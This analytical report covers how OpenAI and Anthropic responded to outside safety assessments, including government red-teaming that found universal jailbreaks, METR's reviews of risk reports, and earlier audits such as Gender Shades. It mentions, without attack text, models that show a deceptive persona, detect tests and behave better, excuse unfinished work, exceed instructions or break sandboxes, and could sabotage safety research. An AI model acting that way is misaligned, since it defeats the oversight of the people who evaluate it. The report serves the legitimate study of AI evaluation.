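From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met roughly once a week. After each set of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again.

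The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect harmful content). OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of fix, or whether any led to no fix. According to the system card, which covers an overlapping set of tests, the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

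According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. This is better evidence of improvement than the number of patches because it indicates how hard the next attack would be.

Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. Both government institutes had attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Anthropic gave them models with and without safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

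Anthropic patched some of the flaws individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Todorova and Durisin would probably call this restructuring "transformation." Anthropic kept giving the testers access to newer versions, but its account includes no results for the new design.

### Why developers repair these flaws

The developers' cases largely avoid the obstacles that kept most of the invented bank's 40 findings from being acted on. A working attack is easy to reproduce, especially when the tester can explain it to the engineers the same week. Responsibility is also clear. OpenAI sends every weakness found after release in ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards to a "rapid remediation" team, which confirms it and fixes the gap. The repairs rarely threaten a launch. The two flaws CAISI found were in a product already on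 the market, and OpenAI can update the automated monitors around a model much faster than it can train a new model.

The developers' safety staff also do much the same work as the testers, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. The institutes learned from the developers too, because OpenAI and Anthropic had explained their policies and safeguards beforehand. This let the institutes write findings in terms that the engineers already used.

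In a smaller test of ChatGPT Agent, the research organization FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent's biological safeguards and found three partial flaws, each of which let an attacker past some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI published this warning, along with FAR.AI's judgment that the agent seemed more resistant than comparable models, but did not mention any repair or redesign in its summary. Engineers have less to demonstrate when they fix a partial flaw, and they can't resolve a criticism of the design with a single patch.

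### When a patch leaves similar attacks open

In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and may well have fixed the flaw, but the institute couldn't check the final safeguards because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

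The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those specific jailbreaks before launch, and reports that by then it had also addressed everything four private red teams found. Counting the findings OpenAI acted on would therefore suggest very high uptake, even though the institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

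OpenAI's staff were presumably as capable when they worked on these jailbreaks as when they fixed the two flaws CAISI found in a day, so the difference has more to do with the problem than with their expertise. Causal ambiguity, one of the main obstacles in Szulanski's study, is a likely cause. Here it means that engineers can block a known attack without knowing what else would get through.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense of releasing GPT-5.6 anyway. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them hard to find. The institute could also see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers can't. How much longer an attacker would need without that access is unclear. Other developers' models have such weaknesses too. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the institute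 bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, although safeguards had improved.

By September 2026, OpenAI was checking a new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. Old findings can therefore help OpenAI find flaws in later models as well as fix the models originally tested. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6. The improvement suggests that OpenAI is making progress against jailbreaks more broadly, but if the tests contain attacks that OpenAI also used in training, they overstate how well Astra would resist new ones.

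### A report whose seriousness Anthropic disputed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it and a related model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement, Anthropic said the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

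After reviewing the evidence, Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

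A developer may therefore repair a flaw that it doesn't consider serious. Two of Anthropic's newest models were off the market, and repairing the flaw was probably the quickest way to restore them. As in Gujarat, the pressure came from a government, but Gujarat's regulator had legal limits to apply, while in this case there was no agreed way to decide how serious the flaw was.

The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. By November Anthropic had reduced unnecessary blocking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic rated the model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If that rating is right, many of the earlier blocks added little protection.

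After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria, but there is little public evidence about how Amazon's technique rates on some of them.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Evidence about Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets attackers do far more than existing tools do | Weaker models gave the same results in Anthropic's tests |
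| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Anthropic says it allowed only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a real attack takes little effort | Anthropic gives no details |
| Discoverability | Others can easily obtain it | Amazon's specialists had it within three days of the release |

A shared scale would help developers and governments decide which findings are urgent. Some disputes would remain, because someone has to score each jailbreak and a developer has an interest in a low score. The Fable 5 case would have been easier to judge if CAISI had published its own assessment of Amazon's report.

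### How far to trust the developers' accounts

Government confirmation of the 2025 repairs is brief. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, both refer readers to the two companies' posts for details. The institutes would be unlikely to recommend these posts if the companies had invented the repairs. But neither notice lists which findings the companies fixed, rejected or left open.

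Even modestly selective publication could make developers look much more responsive than they are. Suppose a developer fixes 60 of 100 reported flaws, then publishes half of the flaws it fixed but only a tenth of those it didn't. Readers would see 30 fixed flaws and 4 unfixed ones, an apparent fix rate of 88 percent instead of 60 percent.

The developer also decides which findings count as flaws. In one test of ChatGPT Agent, 16 specialists with biology-related doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either patched each of these 16 submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many it patched. Some of the submissions may have been mistaken, so patching every one would not necessarily have been better.

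In July 2026 FAR.AI, an outside tester, published its own estimates of what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. The GPT-5.6 result gives some support to OpenAI's argument that the UK institute found jailbreaks more easily because it had inside access, although the institute may also have tried harder.

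The two models whose safeguards held came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the longest-running CAISI agreements, dating from 2024. CAISI announced agreements with Google and xAI only in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Repeated outside testing may have strengthened OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, or companies that already invested heavily in safeguards may have been more willing to invite testers. If testing strengthens safeguards, later Gemini and Grok models should be considerably more expensive to break.

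## AI developers' responses to outside judgments of risk and method

A developer can usually block an attack that a red team demonstrates, but a criticism of the developer's reasoning is harder to settle. If an assessor concludes that the tests are too weak to show a model is safe, or that the developer shouldn't release it, the developer has to run new tests, rewrite its argument or change its plans. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic did a fair amount of retesting and rewriting. But the clearest changes to a release came from the companies' own staff or from the US government.

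### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI can't take back a downloaded model, and attackers can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. So before the release, OpenAI removed the model's refusals itself, trained copies to be better at biology or hacking, and tested whether they reached "High" capability, a level of danger defined in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework.

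METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method of these experiments. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to question the paper's authors. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

OpenAI limited in advance what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, either improve the attack training or add a test, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. Advice to postpone the release for a longer study would have been out of scope.

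| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | Others carried out | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 83 percent of the urgent recommendations and 27 percent of the rest. Weiss's view that research mostly affects minor decisions would suggest the opposite. But the 14-day limit had excluded the most demanding recommendations, so even the urgent ones were fairly small.

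OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. The extra one is probably a request for clear risk criteria, which OpenAI lists as done and METR considers only partly met. The model card, which combines all the reviewers, lists 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These figures don't fit METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. Perhaps OpenAI merged some overlapping recommendations and split others. Measured uptake can depend on how recommendations are counted, even when both sides publish their counts.

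OpenAI changed the experiment in response to two of the urgent recommendations. METR wanted the attack training to include material closer to ProtocolQA, a test in which a model finds and corrects the mistake in a laboratory procedure, so OpenAI added a set of procedures into which another of its models had inserted errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overestimated their performance, and built a new test of the same skill from procedures that aren't available online.

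Three other urgent recommendations mainly changed what OpenAI reported. OpenAI described the resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated the questions the model refused from those it got wrong. METR had also asked for plots showing how biology and hacking scores improved when the model got more computing time or more attempts. OpenAI's card lists plots for both subjects, but METR found them for only one test in the published paper. METR still counted the recommendation as carried out.

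### The missing thresholds

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request from METR, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which baselines the model would have to exceed. ProtocolQA had become a decisive test by then, because it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline.

OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the issue again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

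If the thresholds already exist, publishing them would take little time and no new expertise, so OpenAI was probably reluctant for some other reason. It may have been concerned that a published threshold would make it harder to decide later that a model just above it was acceptable. The reason could also be more innocent, since METR acknowledges that fixed thresholds are difficult to maintain when a developer adds new tests. METR suggests that developers could at least share their thresholds with outside reviewers before testing begins. OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for its new laboratory test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (36.4 percent).

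OpenAI explained why it declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent:

- A reviewer suggested letting the model make several attempts at every test and keeping the best answer. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another suggestion was to estimate how well gpt-oss could fill in where closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious ones.
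- A third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it gave a unique safety signal, and considered broader changes to the criteria out of scope for this release.

An outside expert could check or dispute each of these reasons, which makes them much more useful than a bare refusal. The last reason is hard to evaluate without the thresholds. If a model must pass every test before OpenAI classifies it as High, keeping a test that no model passes prevents any of them from being classified as High, even though an extra test sounds cautious. The new laboratory test gives OpenAI's conclusion some independent support, because every model also fell short of that test's threshold.

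METR's review could still have affected the release, because OpenAI would have had to reconsider if the improved attack training had produced a model at the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which had received METR's recommendations, concluded that the retrained model stayed below that level, and the company released it.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it. Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely mirrored its own. It changed the model's training and released a later version, but did not publish that version's results on the same tests.

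Anthropic technically followed Apollo's advice in full, since it never released the version Apollo had tested, but it was unlikely to release that version anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests on many versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training. A developer gives up little by following advice against deploying an early version if a newer one is already on the way.

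It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed anything else. If Anthropic had already found the problem, its engineers might have made the same training changes without Apollo. An outside warning could still have helped, as it did for the invented bank, which repaired a flaw only after its red team repeated what its own staff had reported. Anthropic's internal records could largely settle this. Apollo's influence was probably small if engineers had begun the changes before it reported, but it deserves more of the credit if the work began or grew afterwards.

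The lack of a retest is a more serious problem. Anthropic had its own evidence that the later version behaved better, but Apollo had designed its scenarios independently and was the obvious group to check this. Publishing Apollo's results for both versions would have shown how much the new training reduced the behavior that led to the warning. It would also have shown whether Apollo still advised against release. If it did, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or explain why it disagreed.

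While reviewing a report on Opus 4 in the second half of 2025, METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model and about how well the remedies had worked. Anthropic showed METR some evidence that the public did not see and allowed METR to talk to Apollo about its tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

That review was the first of three in which METR examined Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose very little risk of catastrophe. Two concerned sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later disaster, such as by hiding flaws in code or undermining safety research. The third concerned the risk that AI automates research and development.

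METR grades its criticisms of a report as minor (very unlikely to change the conclusion), significant (creating real doubt about one of the claims) or critical (would probably overturn the conclusion). In each case, Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's criticisms, and METR then revised its review.

| METR's review | Significant issues | Minor issues | How long the model had been public |
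|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | From 6 to 3 | From 17 to 9 | About five months for Opus 4 |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | From 8 to 6 | From 15 to 9 | Weeks |
| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | One fewer | One fewer | Months |

The first review led Anthropic to correct a claim about how it had trained its own model. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out, partly to catch bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic investigated further when METR asked for details, and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its risk report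 and later published information about the problem.

Anthropic had the expertise and data to find this mistake alone, but it did not look until METR asked for details. METR contributed persistence more than knowledge that Anthropic lacked, although such missing knowledge is central to the theory of absorptive capacity.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists the issues that Anthropic resolved between February and March 2026, two of which were significant. First, Anthropic had assumed in its argument that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although they could plausibly arise at other stages of training. Second, METR wanted the report to define which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so that people could test for them.

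The six minor issues were similar. In two, Anthropic had made a claim without giving its reasoning, such as that a small amount of poisoned training data would have little effect next to ordinary data. In a third, Anthropic had combined two claims that METR wanted it to separate. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered the spread of harmful behavior between copies of the model only inside the company, and that an AI might find more ways to gain extra permissions than any single employee would. The last issue was the model's habit of making excuses for unfinished work, which METR saw as a possible sign that it would mislead the people monitoring it.

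Anthropic could address some of METR's criticisms by rewriting its report, but most of the six significant issues that remained called for new experiments. METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 could detect when it was being tested and might behave better as a result. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it affected the model's behavior, and to test directly how well the model could reason without revealing that reasoning.

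Anthropic left out a statement that would have taken only a sentence or two, so the cost of experiments doesn't explain everything it left undone. METR thought the report should state that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The 2025 report had included a similar statement.

In its October 2025 review, METR warned that Anthropic's tests might be less reliable if models recognized them as tests, and recommended new ways to estimate the upper limit of what models could do in tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. The same two issues were its main disagreements with Anthropic in its March 2026 review. Anthropic may have been working on both in the meantime. Its models had also improved, so tests that were hard enough for Opus 4 might have been too easy for Opus 4.6.

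The reviews also include advice about how Anthropic operates. In March, METR recommended increasing monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from about 10 percent coverage to nearly 100 percent. Counting issues removed from a report doesn't show whether Anthropic followed advice like this.

### The staff survey

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but was very unsure how much this mattered.

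The sample was also very small. Even if 17 percent of the company's researchers believed the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

In May METR reviewed the part on automated research in another Anthropic report, dated February 2026, and this time found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the report's staff survey for, among other things, its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

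METR recommended surveying more people, giving them more detailed answer options and changing the framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning. Anthropic had written the report before METR criticized its use of a survey in March, so repeating the method doesn't show that it ignored the advice. The surveys it ran after May are a fairer test of whether it listened. If it did, they should have more participants and more detailed answer options, and Anthropic should describe any follow-up.

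### When the model is already public

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but in 2026 it did so partly because of evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field of research.

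A few weeks without a visible incident are less reassuring when the danger is likely to take longer to show. Suppose tests leave a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 50 percent chance of causing a visible incident in its first weeks. If no incident occurs, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2.6 percent. But if the danger is slow, hidden sabotage with only a 10 percent chance of being discovered that early, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent.

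A developer can't use evidence that it gets only after releasing a model to decide whether to release it. METR's reviews of Anthropic were much broader than its review of gpt-oss, but they came too late to affect the release. The gpt-oss review came early enough, but OpenAI restricted it to small changes. An assessor would need both early access and a broad scope to have a real chance of changing a release decision.

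### Releases that were delayed or restricted in 2026

The US government had more influence over a release in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. OpenAI planned to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by ...", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

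This is the closest case to an outside assessment delaying a release, but the government seems to have asked for the restriction while it was still reviewing the model, so OpenAI was responding to a request for caution rather than to a finding. The request followed an executive order that called on AI companies to submit new models for review voluntarily, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because the government had just imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5.

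By contrast, when the UK AI Security Institute showed OpenAI working jailbreaks of the same model, OpenAI responded with patches. It restricted the release only in response to the US government, which had power over the company. This comparison covers only one model and two very different outsiders, but it fits the Gujarat experiment, where factories seem to have responded mainly to the threat of penalties.

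OpenAI and Anthropic presented two later delays as their own decisions. In September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to develop stronger protections against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

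These delays show that the two companies will sometimes put off a model when they think the risk is too high. Outsiders may have contributed indirectly. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, and within about a month OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and postponed GPT-6.1. If the report influenced those decisions, that would be an example of what Weiss called conceptual use. But OpenAI had also disclosed further incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions, and those incidents alone could explain both decisions.

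### What developers promise

Under developers' procedures, outside findings can inform a release decision, but the company makes the decision. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gathered evidence from its own tests and from outside partners, and consulted outside experts about the final results. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. Anthropic's description of this process includes no requirement to respond to each outside finding.

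More recent promises are mostly about access. In September 2026 Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI also said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). If OpenAI follows through, assessors could raise concerns while engineers can still change the training. But OpenAI could grant this access and still ignore everything the assessors report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

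Developers can also withhold voluntary access. In the same month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute later reported on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic's refusal was not permanent. Still, an assessor that can lose access to the next model has little power to insist that developers respond to its findings.

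The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest count of how developers respond. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

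Companies probably acted on more than 14 percent of the findings, because the Belfer researchers counted a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the outsider. Developers' own accounts of their security repairs are selective and probably overstate how often they act on findings. The Belfer researchers started from the assessors' reports, so they also counted findings that a developer would not want to publicize.

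### The client's control over publication

OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed METR's texts before publication. The known changes are small, but one removed a detail about the request for clear risk criteria, the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully carried out. In its post on gpt-oss, METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers its drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

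Anthropic made no changes to METR's October 2025 review. In the March 2026 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had the right to block that review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. But Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future clients to be able to remove only sensitive information.

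### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also depend on employees willing to explain how a company works. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI was not more specific, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired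 them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

The researchers gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. They say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she had been given access to for recruiting, and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about less monitorable AI designs. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'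 firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

The two sides disagree most obviously about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss people who mishandled confidential material, even if they meant well. But it hasn't said publicly which disclosures broke which rule, so other employees can't easily tell what they may discuss with an assessor. Some will probably say less to be safe.

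This would make outside assessments less useful even if OpenAI kept every promise about access. Korbak was what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper. METR's most productive exchange with Anthropic began when METR asked for more detail about an answer that turned out to be wrong. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to volunteer such details. The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with them.

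## Changes to AI products after commissioned and uncommissioned audits

Outsiders can also audit an AI product without asking the company, if they can buy access to it. They choose what to test and when to publish, but they can't question the engineers or read internal records. The best-known audit of this kind is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. A follow-up study checked whether the products it tested had changed.

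### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In some widely used sets of photographs, only about 5 percent of the people had darker skin, so a product could fail on most darker-skinned people and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photographs of members of parliament, 46 percent of whom had darker skin and 45 percent of whom were women.

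In May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. All three companies received the study in December with the company names removed, and it was published with the names in February 2018. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same three products and added one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a smaller company. The table shows each product's error rate.

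| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named in 2018) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

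The study is much more informative because it includes Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, their products should have been about as accurate as those of the named companies by August 2018. Instead, their error rates for darker-skinned women were close to those of the named companies before the audit.

The comparison still can't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose them at random, but picked Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, although nobody had published an error rate for its product.

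Even if the audit caused the changes, the study can't separate the effects of private notice, bad publicity and public comparison with competitors, because the named companies were subject to all three. Raji and Buolamwini think competition mattered, because once one company improves its product, the others look worse. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the study, while Microsoft and Megvii took about six months and released theirs a day apart.

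### How far the improvement went

The companies did not have the test photographs in 2018, so they could not have trained their products on them. Later results on the same photographs are less reliable because, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns, companies may have used them in training by then. On a different collection, that paper found that Microsoft's product was right for 96.3 to 99.8 percent of people, depending on the demographic group, which suggests that its improvement was not limited to one test. But *Two-Face* (2021), using other photographs, found that accuracy differed by at least 25 percent between ethnic groups in each product it tested. Microsoft's product was the most accurate overall, but it was less accurate for Black women than for any other group.

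*Saving Face* (2020) compared Microsoft and Amazon, which had both released new versions after public audits, with Clarifai, whose gender classification nobody had publicly audited. Clarifai had larger gaps between groups when classifying gender. Unaudited products had also shown larger gaps in 2018, when Amazon's was one of them. On other tasks, such as guessing a person's age, all three companies' products still tended to do worst on women and people with darker skin, so the companies may have fixed what the audits measured without fixing the cause.

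IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made larger changes in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Gender Shades had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests probably explain the timing. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

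Buolamwini and Gebru needed only access that any software developer could buy. A similar audit of a current AI model can be riskier for the auditor. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major AI developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers who test models in good faith. The developers' terms often forbid such tests, and researchers who report flaws can lose their accounts.

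### Meta's civil rights audit

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has commissioned two broad audits and published follow-up reports on both. Many of the recommendations concerned its policies and staff rather than the AI it uses to detect forbidden posts and decide who sees which ads.

Laura Murphy, a civil rights leader, and a team of lawyers audited Facebook's effect on civil rights from 2018 to 2020. Facebook commissioned the audit under public pressure. Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had urged it to allow one, according to the final report (Facebook, 2020). In Facebook's *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020), chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg warned that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

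The audit produced a list of 117 items, including recommendations and steps the company had already taken. Meta (2021) published the status of every item 16 months after the final report.

| Subject | Items | Implemented | In progress or ongoing | Under evaluation | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and census | 37 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Responsibility for civil rights inside the company | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
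| Content moderation | 32 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity and inclusion | 21 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithmic bias | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Advertising | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 117 | 65 | 42 | 8 | 2 |

Meta had implemented 56 percent of the recommendations, but none of those on bias in its algorithms. It was developing guidelines and tools for finding bias, and testing a process for giving teams advice on fairness. It was still evaluating whether to make bias checks and training mandatory for every team that builds AI models, which would have affected far more of its engineers.

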